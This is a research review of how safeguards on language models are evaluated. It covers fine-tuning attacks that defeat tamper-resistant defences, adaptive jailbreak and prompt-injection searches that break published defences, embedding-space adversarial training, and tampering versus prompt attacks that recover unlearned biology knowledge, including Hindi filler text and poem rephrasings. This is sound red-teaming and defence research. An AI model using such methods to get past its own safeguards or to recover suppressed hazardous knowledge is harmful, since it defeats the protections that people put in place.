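Several groups have built safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, and tested them by fine-tuning the protected models on harmful material. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests for two of these safeguards.

The designers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi's team kept the code and settings but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different seeds, which was enough to make the defence fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested the other safeguard, TAR, against 28 attackers and up to 5,000 training steps, and concluded that it was the first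 method to prove robust under the rigorous testing it considered. TAR also failed under different seeds. Different training software, slightly different training settings or a small change to the format of the test prompts could also change the results for the two safeguards.

Qi and colleagues stayed within the designers' threat models, so they were testing the original claims. They recommend narrower claims, such as those made for burglary safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows that the rating covers that kind of attack but not one lasting an hour.

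In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time alone. They surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and tested six on four open-weight models. They trained each defended model for three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, separately at each of three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). A judging model scored the replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

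The team attributes this to how developers build such defences. Developers typically train the model to withstand a short simulated attack or limited changes to its weights, but an attacker can go further after the model is released.

However, "more harmful than at release" is a weak criterion, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harm score of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it also made the model less capable. The defended version scored 0.425 on general tests, against 0.664 for the undefended version. VAA might also fail after more than the three passes through the data that were tested. In most runs, the harm rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so an evaluator would not have had to train for long to discover that most of these defences were weak.

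Stopping fine-tuning too late can also hide harm. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked VAA-protected Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, the harm score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost its general abilities. A real attacker could keep the version from the peak. Evaluators should therefore record the highest harm score reached during the attack and how capable the model was at that point. For a similar reason, *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, whereas older tests measured it only before and after.

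### People against automated search

In image classification, algorithms that need little compute find adversarial examples far better than any person could. Elsewhere in computer security, people use software but come up with most new attacks themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are closer to ordinary computer security.

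They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they picked the method that looked most promising and adapted it. Their methods included gradients, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding successful attempts) and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They reached success rates above 90 percent against most of the defences. One defence, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent against a fixed set of attacks, but the adapted search succeeded in 96 percent of cases. Gradient methods again performed disappointingly, and the team generally recommends methods that work directly on text.

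The team also held a competition with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. The team could compare the participants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69 percent of these, with up to 800 attempts at each. For every combination, at least one participant succeeded.

That comparison favors the participants because it compares one run of the search with many people. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some tasks than others. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

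The participants had less information than the search. They were not told whether a defence was in place, while the search received a confidence score after each attempt when it attacked a filter. Evaluators relying on the search alone would have reported no success in nearly a third of the cases, although somebody with less information could break every one of those. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its attempts, and a current model might close much of the gap. But evaluators still lack a standard method they can trust. According to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), standardised attacks have largely solved this problem for image classifiers, but nothing equivalent exists yet for jailbreaks.

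### How to tell whether a search was good enough

An attack used to test a defence should at least succeed when the defence is removed. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, although the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases. If evaluators had added a defence and tried only the template, they would have measured zero harm and learned nothing about the defence.

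This check can't show that the search was adequate, because the defence itself may obstruct the search. The attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded on every request against all three undefended models but got stuck on the randomised defences.

The check also requires a reliable judge, since false alarms make a poor search look effective on the undefended model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that automated judges overstated attack success by up to 213 percent, more than three times the rate human evaluators found. Nasr's team had a related problem when one of their automated attackers raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times. This exploited a habit of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The team checked its successful attacks by hand.

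Evaluators can also check whether attack success levels off as the budget grows, though a plateau can mean either that there is nothing left to find or that the search is stuck. Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019 that researchers plot attack success against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps adds nothing. The attack on Llama 3 had not levelled off at 100 steps, since its success rate rose from 88.0 to 99.3 percent when the limit went up to 500. The search in the competition did level off, usually after 100 to 200 attempts out of 800, but participants broke all the combinations it had missed.

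Repeating the search from different starting points helps tell these apart. When three runs of the same attack end at 42, 82 and 4 percent, at least two stopped well short of what was possible. Three runs that agree are more reassuring, but they can all be stuck for the same reason.

That is why evaluators should try several unrelated attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two attacks has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious weakness. If they fail for independent reasons, the chance that both miss it is only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the same obstacle defeats both, the chance stays at 30 percent, and adding more attacks of the same kind won't lower it. Most of the 28 attackers in the original tests of TAR were variations on fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead tried two simple attacks that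 involve no further training on models protected by TAR and a similar safeguard. The attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model, the safeguard and the set of requests.

Running different attacks can also reveal that one of them is broken. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs for image classifiers. Something is wrong with a gradient attack if a single large step does better than many small ones, if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Another warning sign is that the attack does no better when larger changes to the image are allowed.

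The most direct way to check a search is to run it where a successful attack is certain to exist. For image classifiers, evaluators can do this by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the image. There is no test this simple for language models, but evaluators can plant a weakness. One team could train a copy of the defended model to give harmful help under a condition that only that team knows. A second team would then run its usual search on the copy.

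If the second team finds all of 20 weaknesses planted in this way, the planters can be 95 percent confident that the search finds at least 86 percent of weaknesses of that kind. A search with a lower detection rate would find all 20 less than 5 percent of the time (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). Evaluators need this detection rate to judge how much a failed attack should reassure them. But the estimate applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than those that training leaves by accident. The planters must also leave the defence working in the copy, or the test will omit an obstacle that could make the search fail on the real system.

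## Does robustness to impossible inputs carry over to possible ones?

Even a perfect search can only find attacks in the set it looks through. In many tests, most of that set is inputs that could never occur, such as vectors that match no word or statistics that no network traffic could have. Testers use these inputs because they are much easier to produce than realistic ones. Withstanding every input in the set guarantees safety from real attackers only if coverage holds, meaning that the test attacker can do everything a real attacker could.

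### Changing the numbers or changing the object

A malware detector classifies a file using numbers called features, such as how often each byte occurs in it. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly. A problem-space attack changes the file itself, and the detector then computes the features of the changed file. The same distinction applies to sentences and network traffic. Real attackers normally have to work in the problem space, because they need a file that runs, a sentence that makes sense or traffic that a network can carry.

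Features often depend on one another. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a detector for botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Its features include the total number of bytes a, the number of connections b and the bytes per connection c. Real traffic always satisfies

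a = b × c.

Suppose some traffic consists of 10 connections of 600 bytes each, or 6,000 bytes in total. A feature-space attack might lower the total to 5,700 without changing the other two numbers. This may fool the detector, but no traffic can have that combination of features. A criminal who wants a total of 5,700 also has to change another of these numbers, for instance by sending 570 bytes per connection.

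An attacker who can set all three numbers to anything can describe every possible kind of traffic, so coverage holds. But testers usually also limit the size of the changes. Suppose the test attacker can change each number by at most 500. A criminal who opens two more connections of 600 bytes each raises the total by 1,200, which is over the limit. The test attacker can't describe this simple, possible change, even though it can describe a lot of impossible traffic.

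Attackers usually can't work backwards from a list of features to a file that has them. A problem-space attacker therefore has to change the file itself, check that it still works and see how the detector responds. For Windows malware, this took Dyrmishi's team an average of 45.3 seconds per example, while changing the features directly took 0.002 seconds. The team wanted to know whether training a classifier on the fast, unrealistic attacks could protect it from realistic ones.

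### Three domains, seven datasets

In each domain, the team trained one version of a classifier normally, one on examples from an unrealistic attack, and one on examples from a realistic attack. They then attacked all three versions realistically and measured their robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the percentage of attacked inputs that a classifier still gets right, so the harm is the percentage it gets wrong.

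For text, the unrealistic attack swapped characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading service caught 87 percent of the successful character swaps but only 7 percent of the synonym attacks.

For botnets, the unrealistic attack followed the gradient and ignored the equations relating the features, and none of its examples satisfied them. The realistic attack changed one feature and then adjusted the related ones to match. For malware, the team tried three feature-space attacks, one of which satisfied all the constraints they could write down. The realistic attack, AIMED, altered the program file and ran it to check that it still worked.

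| Dataset | Normal training (%) | Trained on unrealistic attacks (%) | Trained on realistic attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News (AG News) | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 75.35 to 76.83 | 95.24 |

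The text rows show robust accuracy against TextFooler. The pattern was similar against a second synonym attack, which the team had not used in training. On the tweets, robust accuracy against this second attack was 18 percent after normal training, 28 percent after training on character swaps and 45 percent after training on TextFooler.

Training on impossible examples gave complete protection against the botnet attack and reduced ordinary performance less than training on realistic ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the Virut detector's score on unaltered traffic fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training on impossible examples and to 71.9 after training on realistic ones. The Rbot detector scored only 63.5 without any attack, so it isn't a good detector despite its perfect robust accuracy.

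Extra computation did not solve the problem in the other two domains. Four times as many character-swapped examples did not close the gap for text, and 6,000 malware examples worked no better than 1,500. Training with a malware attack that obeyed the known constraints left robust accuracy at 75.75 percent, slightly below the result of normal training.

### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explained these differences by comparing the direction and distance that the two kinds of attack move an input in feature space. They measured agreement in direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For size, they divided the distance moved by the distance to the nearest original example of the attacker's target class.

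In the botnet tests, unrealistic and realistic changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris data, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets often use, so a detector that had learned not to rely on that feature was protected from both. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the changes averaged 0.02 or less in size for the unrealistic attacks and 42.26 for AIMED.

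That last average may be misleading. The same table gives a standard deviation of 629 for an unrealistic attack whose average is 0.02, which is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative. If the 629 belongs to AIMED instead, a few extreme files probably account for much of its average of 42.

Character swaps and synonyms moved the film reviews and tweets in nearly the same direction (0.89 and 0.92) and by similar distances, yet the swaps gave much less protection, so direction and size don't explain the text results on their own. The team also attributes the difference to the synonym attacks being more spread out. For positive film reviews, the synonym examples were 72 percent more dispersed than the character swaps, which clustered in a few places and left other weaknesses untouched.

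This account is plausible, but three domains are too few to establish a rule for predicting when unrealistic training will work. A developer also needs some realistic examples to make the comparison. The team also concludes that unrealistic examples that don't help in small numbers never will, but a fourfold increase is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

The coverage argument assumes a model that withstands everything the test attacker can do. Training on an attack doesn't ensure this, so the failures of the training method tested in the study don't contradict the argument. The study reports accuracy only on realistic attacks and unaltered inputs, and a detector that fails against AIMED may also fail against the feature-space attacks it trained on.

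Some of the unrealistic attacks were no stronger than the realistic ones. For example, an attacker who can only swap characters can't replace "poorly" with "faintly". The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradients, so the team ran the gradient attack on a separate neural network and trained the forest on the resulting examples. These examples could not exist as files, but they involved much smaller changes than AIMED made and targeted a different model.

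### How far apart words are

For a language model, embeddings are the features and typed text is the object. An attacker who can set the embeddings to any values can reproduce every prompt of the same length. But researchers often confine embedding attacks to a small region around the original prompt, as they do with pixels. A small change to a word's embedding usually doesn't give the embedding of another word, though a small change to a picture's pixels does give another picture.

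*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured these distances in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. It defines the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The proofs covered changes of 0.001 to 0.002. A region of that size around a token contains infinitely many vectors but no other token, so a proof about that region doesn't cover any word substitutions. The paper describes its proofs as covering continuous changes to the embeddings, not word substitutions.

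Larger regions may include only some neighbours. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a bound that can cover swaps between tokens with similar embeddings, but notes that other swaps exceed its certified radius.

Researchers can also choose the region so that it includes the substitutions they care about. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the convex hull of a word and its permitted synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. If the permitted words are "good", "fine" and "great", one point in the hull is 0.5 times the vector for "good" plus 0.3 times the vector for "fine" and 0.2 times the vector for "great". No word has that embedding. But putting all the weight on one word gives that word's own vector, so the hull contains every permitted substitute.

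Dong's team trained small film-review classifiers on attacks within regions of different shapes, then attacked them with real synonyms. One classifier's accuracy under attack was 1.0 percent after normal training, 20.1 percent after training on a ball around the original words, 64.7 percent after training on a box large enough to contain all the synonyms, and 79.0 percent after training on their convex hull. The region's shape may not explain the whole difference because, unlike the ball method, the hull method also trained the word vectors to be more robust.

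Nearly all points in the hull are as impossible as those in the ball. But Dong's team found that staying close to real words helped, and they added a term to the attack that favours putting most of the weight on one word. In one comparison, accuracy under a synonym attack was 61.6 percent without this term and 75.7 percent with it at moderate strength.

The same idea works for proofs. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) considers an attacker who may replace only a few words or characters in a sentence. The method builds a region from sentences with a single replacement and extends it to cover the permitted number. This region is tighter than a box around all the permitted sentences, which would also contain sentences in which every word has changed at once, so a proof for the box would have to rule out far more than the attacker can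 do. The tighter region still includes impossible inputs, but a proof that the classification stays the same throughout it also covers every permitted sentence.

### Training language models on vectors

Developers of language models have a practical reason to train on impossible inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than the text attacks of the time, and they take much less computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests even while an attack altered the embeddings, then tested whether this also stopped text attacks. Their training needed at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that used text attacks.

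The results varied with the model and the attack. The team trained Mistral 7B against an attack that could move each token's embedding by up to 5 percent of the average embedding's length. Before training, attacks that added a string of tokens chosen with gradients succeeded on 87.5 percent of requests, and afterward they succeeded on 17.5 percent. When a second language model rewrote the requests, the success rate fell only from 90 to 77.5 percent. On Phi-3-Mini, another version of the training reduced the two rates from 25 and 40 percent to zero. The team used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

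The robustness gains in these tests came from the embedding attacks. When the team ran the second version of the training without them, the success rate of the gradient-chosen strings changed by no more than one request in 40. The team also reported a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to gradient-chosen strings. However, that correlation (reported p-value 0.0075) is based on only four models, all versions of Google's Gemma.

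An embedding attack of unlimited size still broke every trained model. The strong attacker's worst-case harm remained high, so the coverage argument gives no guarantee about text attacks on these models. Any protection against text attacks has to come from how training happens to generalise.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models against attacks on their embeddings and on activations in four layers. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate of attack strings chosen using gradients from 19.7 to 0.9 percent. Ordinary training to refuse harmful requests achieved most of that improvement without impossible inputs, lowering the rate to 3.9 percent. The attacks during training mattered more when a second model rewrote the requests. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of those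 requests from 8.9 to 14.3 percent, while the full method lowered it to 3.3 percent. The team could still find successful prompts by hand.

*MixAT* (2025) counted a request as broken if any of seven kinds of prompt succeeded, including the plain request. After training on embedding attacks, 67.5 to 92.5 percent of requests were broken, depending on the model. Training on real paraphrases of harmful requests did no better, at 70 to 100 percent. But when the embedding attacks started from the paraphrases as well as the original requests, the figure fell to 7.5 to 25 percent. The impossible inputs were useful when training also included a wider range of possible ones.

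This combination still left a model vulnerable to a new attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) wrote attack prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it write a request that could have come before. These "inpainting" prompts succeeded on 77 percent of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with *MixAT*'s method, even though that version had also trained on gradient-chosen strings. The table shows success rates for other versions of the model, on 100 harmful requests.

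| Training of Llama 3 8B | Gradient-chosen strings (%) | Many random variations (%) | Inpainting (%) | At least one attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Activation attacks | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Inpainting prompts with embedding attacks | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The last column also counts plain requests and requests rewritten by a second model. An evaluator who tested the embedding-trained model with only the first two attacks would have found harmful responses to no more than 4 percent of requests, while ordinary-looking text could produce them for 88 percent. The judge's false alarms are unlikely to explain the difference, since the same judge found no successes among the random variations. The improvement in the bottom row is weaker evidence, because that model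 trained on prompts from the same generator that later attacked it. It also refused more harmless requests than the original model.

A small training region can't fully explain the 88 percent. Hu and colleagues limited the number of steps in the training attack but not how far it could move the embeddings, so in principle it could reach any prompt with the same number of tokens. But the model is trained only on the points the attack actually reaches, and a short search from a fixed list of requests reaches few of them. Hu and colleagues argue that embedding training deals well with the worst changes near each request but uses too few kinds of request.

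They tested this by generating 1,000 prompts for each harmful request and training on either the 16 that worked best or the 16 that worked worst. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless questions, the inpainting attack succeeded 22 percent of the time against the model trained on the best prompts and 61 percent against the one trained on the worst. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave a success rate of 54 percent, so it protected the model better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

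Activation attacks may also produce too few kinds of answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that such attacks usually push the model towards one fixed harmful reply or suppress its tendency to refuse, so the model complies. Real jailbreaks can also lead it into role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code or another language. The paper's method searches for several changes to the activations at once and rewards them for having different effects.

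There is some theory on why embedding training helps. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied simplified transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that predict numbers from examples in their input. They proved an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound falls as the radius of the embedding attacks used in training grows. However, the inputs in their model are continuous, and a small change to an input always makes a small change to its embedding, so the proof does not account for the gaps between discrete words.

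For some purposes, developers may do better to train on text attacks than on embedding attacks. *SecPO* (2026) compared six ways of using embedding attacks to train Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injections. After this training, attacks succeeded between 2.2 and 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The differences among the lowest rates are small, and the comparison covered only one model and one training method. The researchers used text attacks for the rest of their experiments, partly because the attackers they were defending against could supply only text.

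## Do attacks on a model's weights and activations predict attacks by prompt?

Evaluators who attack a finished model's internals must decide what the result implies about users who can only send prompts. In February 2025, Che and colleagues published the most direct test of whether such attacks predict attacks by prompt. They suppressed biology knowledge in copies of a language model, tried to recover it both by prompting and by tampering with the internals, and compared the results model by model.

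A tampering result could give evaluators a bound, a prediction or a ranking. A bound is a number at least as high as the harm from prompts. A prediction is a rough estimate of that harm. A ranking orders models by their vulnerability to prompts. A test can give one of these without the others, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Worst prompt attack (%) | Test A (%) | Test B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
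| X | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Z | 30 | 65 | 6 |

Test A gives a bound for every model, but a developer who used it to choose the safest model would pick Y, even though prompts do less harm with X. Test B's results are far too low to be bounds, but they rank the models correctly, and anyone who has seen a few prompt results can predict the rest by multiplying test B's results by five. If test B had given 2, 4 and 50, the ranking would still be right, but multiplying by five would no longer work.

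### Suppressing biology knowledge and getting it back

Che's team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses, so harm in this experiment means the percentage of questions the model gets right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance* that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge related to biological threats and does not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause one.

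Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

The original model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 70 percent, which corresponds to knowing 60 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. A score of 28 percent corresponds to knowing 4 percent. But a model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a score in the thirties or low forties may not reflect any recovered knowledge.

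The team applied eight unlearning methods to the model. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains it to do badly on hazardous text and well on ordinary text. RMU pushes its activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, while representation rerouting (RR) pushes them at right angles to the originals. ELM trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J removes the directions in the activations that matter most for the hazardous material. The other three were RepNoise, TAR and a version of RMU with added training against activation attacks (RMU+LAT). The team saved eight checkpoints (intermediate versions) from each method's training and added one published TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

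An unlearning score measured how much biology knowledge each model had lost and subtracted any loss of general ability. For representation rerouting, the WMDP-Bio score fell by 0.44 and the average on general tests by 0.01. The largest possible useful fall, from 0.70 to the guessing level, was 0.45, so the unlearning score was

(0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

GradDiff and TAR scored only 0.17 and 0.09 because their models could barely write fluent text. The team weighted each model by this score when calculating correlations, so low-scoring models had little influence.

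Five attacks used only the prompt. Two used gradients to choose tokens, one searched for tokens using the probabilities the model assigned them, one had a second language model write and improve additions to the prompt, and one was a handwritten opening that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. Six attacks tampered with the model. One altered its embeddings, one altered its activations in one layer, one deleted 15 percent of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The first fine-tuning attack used Wikipedia text, and the other two used biology papers, one changing all the weights and the other training a small set of added weights (LoRA). Every attack had to work on any question, which makes it harder to force the right answer.

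Tampering also took little compute. The best-known gradient-guided prompt attack ran the model at least 5,120 times, while the embedding attack ran it 600 times. The paper describes its fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, though its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 biology texts from a set without hazardous material raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points.

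### A bound that usually held

For each model, the team compared the better of the two fine-tuning attacks on biology text with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also supplied an undisclosed prompt attack, which only team members affiliated with the institute could access. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This result is probably the better guide to how well the bound would hold against prompts nobody has thought of, since most of the team couldn't have taken the attack into account when designing the experiment.

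Both figures are weaker evidence than 65 independent tests would provide, because the eight checkpoints of each method come from a single training run and resemble one another. If the models were independent, 64 successes out of 65 would give 95 percent confidence that the bound holds for at least 93 percent of such models. If each method counts once, there are eight successes out of eight, and the 93 percent falls to 69 percent at the same confidence level (0.69<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.05).

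The bound also failed on the original model, which is not among the 65. The best prompt attack raised its score from 70 to 75 percent, and the best tampering attack only to 71. A smaller study of jailbreaks found something similar when it measured how far nine published versions of Llama 3 8B complied with harmful requests under attack. On eight of them, fine-tuning was more effective than the best of five prompt attacks. The exception was a version that its developer had trained to comply with any request. Fine-tuning probably does most of its damage by undoing a defence, and neither the original model in the first study nor this version of Llama had one.

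The jailbreak study also included Cascade, a commercial system from Haize Labs that spreads a prompt attack over several messages. Fine-tuning did not generally do more harm than Cascade. But coverage failed in this comparison, because the team sent each fine-tuned model only one message at a time.

For the unlearned models, an evaluator could have had nearly the same bound without running any attack. The original model scored 70 percent, so anyone who assumed that unlearning had achieved nothing would have used that score as the worst case. Prompt attacks reached 27 to 39 percent on the best checkpoint of each method. Excluding TAR, the best tampering attacks on these checkpoints averaged 65 percent, which tightens the assumed bound by 5 points.

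A failed tampering attack would have been far more informative. Tampering attacks came closest to failing against TAR, which held the score to 36 percent, but its model was hardly usable.

### Two rankings of eight defences

The table gives the scores Che and colleagues reported for the best checkpoint of each method. The ranks were calculated from those scores and do not appear in the paper. Rank 1 is the most resistant model, the one with the lowest score after an attack.

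| Method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Rank, prompts | Rank, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1 | 7 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 2 | 6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 4 | 5 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 5 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6 | 2 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7 | 8 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 8 | 3.5 |

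The bound holds in every row, but it is loose. For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack reached 28 percent and the best tampering attack reached 66 percent. The gap averages 29 points across the eight methods and ranges from 7 for TAR to 40 for GradDiff. Because it varies this much, an evaluator can't estimate what prompts will do by subtracting a fixed amount from the tampering score.

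Nor do the two columns put the methods in the same order. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. Squaring the difference between the two ranks in each row and adding up the results gives 96.5, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 96.5) / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.15.

A developer choosing the most tamper-resistant model that could still write would have picked RMU, which ranked sixth out of eight in resistance to prompt attacks.

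The minus sign means little, because with only eight pairs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual standard. The result also depends on what is ranked. Che's team mostly analysed how far each attack raised a model's score, and ranking the methods by that rise gives about +0.3 instead of −0.15. Several methods are also only a point or two apart in the prompt column. The table therefore can't show that tampering results mislead developers in general, but it gives developers who are worried about prompts no reason to choose between defences by their tampering results.

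### Milder tampering predicted better

Across the 65 models, the best prompt attack tended to succeed more where attacks on embeddings and activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also succeeded more. These attacks gave the clearest predictions, but they were not the ones that gave the bound. The rank correlation of −0.15 doesn't conflict with these results, because it compares one checkpoint per method and uses the most successful tampering attack on each.

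One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on biology papers recovers most of the knowledge whichever method suppressed it, so the results hardly vary. A milder attack succeeds only where the suppression is fragile, and the same may be true of a clever prompt. Consistent with this, when the team grouped the attacks by how similarly they affected the models, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text ended up beside the prompt attacks that did not use gradients.

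The correlations may be partly due to the checkpoints, however. A model early in training has lost little knowledge, so no attack has much to recover. Later checkpoints have lost more, and the success of several attacks may grow together for that reason alone. Che and colleagues warn that the models are not independent and do not formally test the correlations for significance. The correlations with the undisclosed AISI attack were weaker, and only weight deletion and Wikipedia fine-tuning still clearly tracked its success.

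The team also looked for common patterns in the results of all eleven attacks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few weighted combinations of the results that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89 percent of the variation, and the team inferred that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. But the most important combination separated fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks, so attacks can share a few patterns even if the strongest tampering attack has little to do with attacks by prompt. In the jailbreak study, three combinations accounted for 96 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because nine models allow at most eight such combinations.

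The team also ran a more practical test of whether tampering results help predict how well the worst prompt attack on each model will succeed. They based each prediction on the results of a few other attacks. To simulate an unfamiliar defence, they fitted the formula without any models from one unlearning method, then tested it on those models. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when only prompt attacks were available and 0.83 when tampering attacks were available too. According to an appendix, adding tampering attacks increased the share of variation explained by 5 to 10 percentage points.

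This comparison favours tampering, because the team reported the best set of attacks in each case. With one prompt attack held out, the remaining five make 5 sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks makes 330 sets, including the original 5, so the best of the 330 can't do worse than the best of the 5. Some improvement could appear even if the tampering results contained no useful information. But Che and colleagues argue that the test understates the value of tampering, because the two most effective prompt attacks had similar results (a correlation of 0.88) and each was easy to predict from the other. A truly new prompt attack might resemble the known ones less.

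Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, as opposed to the worst one. The prompt attacks already correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97.

Predictions also weakened when the questions changed. Models' scores on AISI's own test of biology capabilities had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. Once the team accounted for that correlation, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio added little to predictions of performance on AISI's test. A developer who has measured how much of one body of knowledge recovers can't assume that another will recover to the same extent.

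### Would better prompts change the result?

The low scores in the prompt column might be due to weak prompt attacks. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested the same eight unlearning methods with much simpler attacks, such as rephrasing a question as a poem or putting irrelevant text in front of it. Unlearning with ELM had lowered the score of another model, Zephyr 7B, from 66.5 percent to about 30 percent, and Hindi filler text raised it back to 57.3 percent. ELM versions of Llama 3 also regained some accuracy, and no other method showed a comparable recovery.

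If Hindi text worked as well on Che's ELM model, the best prompt attack would reach about 57 percent instead of 38. The tampering score of 71 would still be a bound, and a much tighter one than it seemed in 2025. For ELM, the tampering score indicated a weakness that five more elaborate prompt attacks had largely missed. It indicated a similar weakness in representation rerouting, but Jang and colleagues found no significant recovery there. Replacing 38 with 57 in the table would make the rank correlation about −0.04, so the two orders would still look unrelated.

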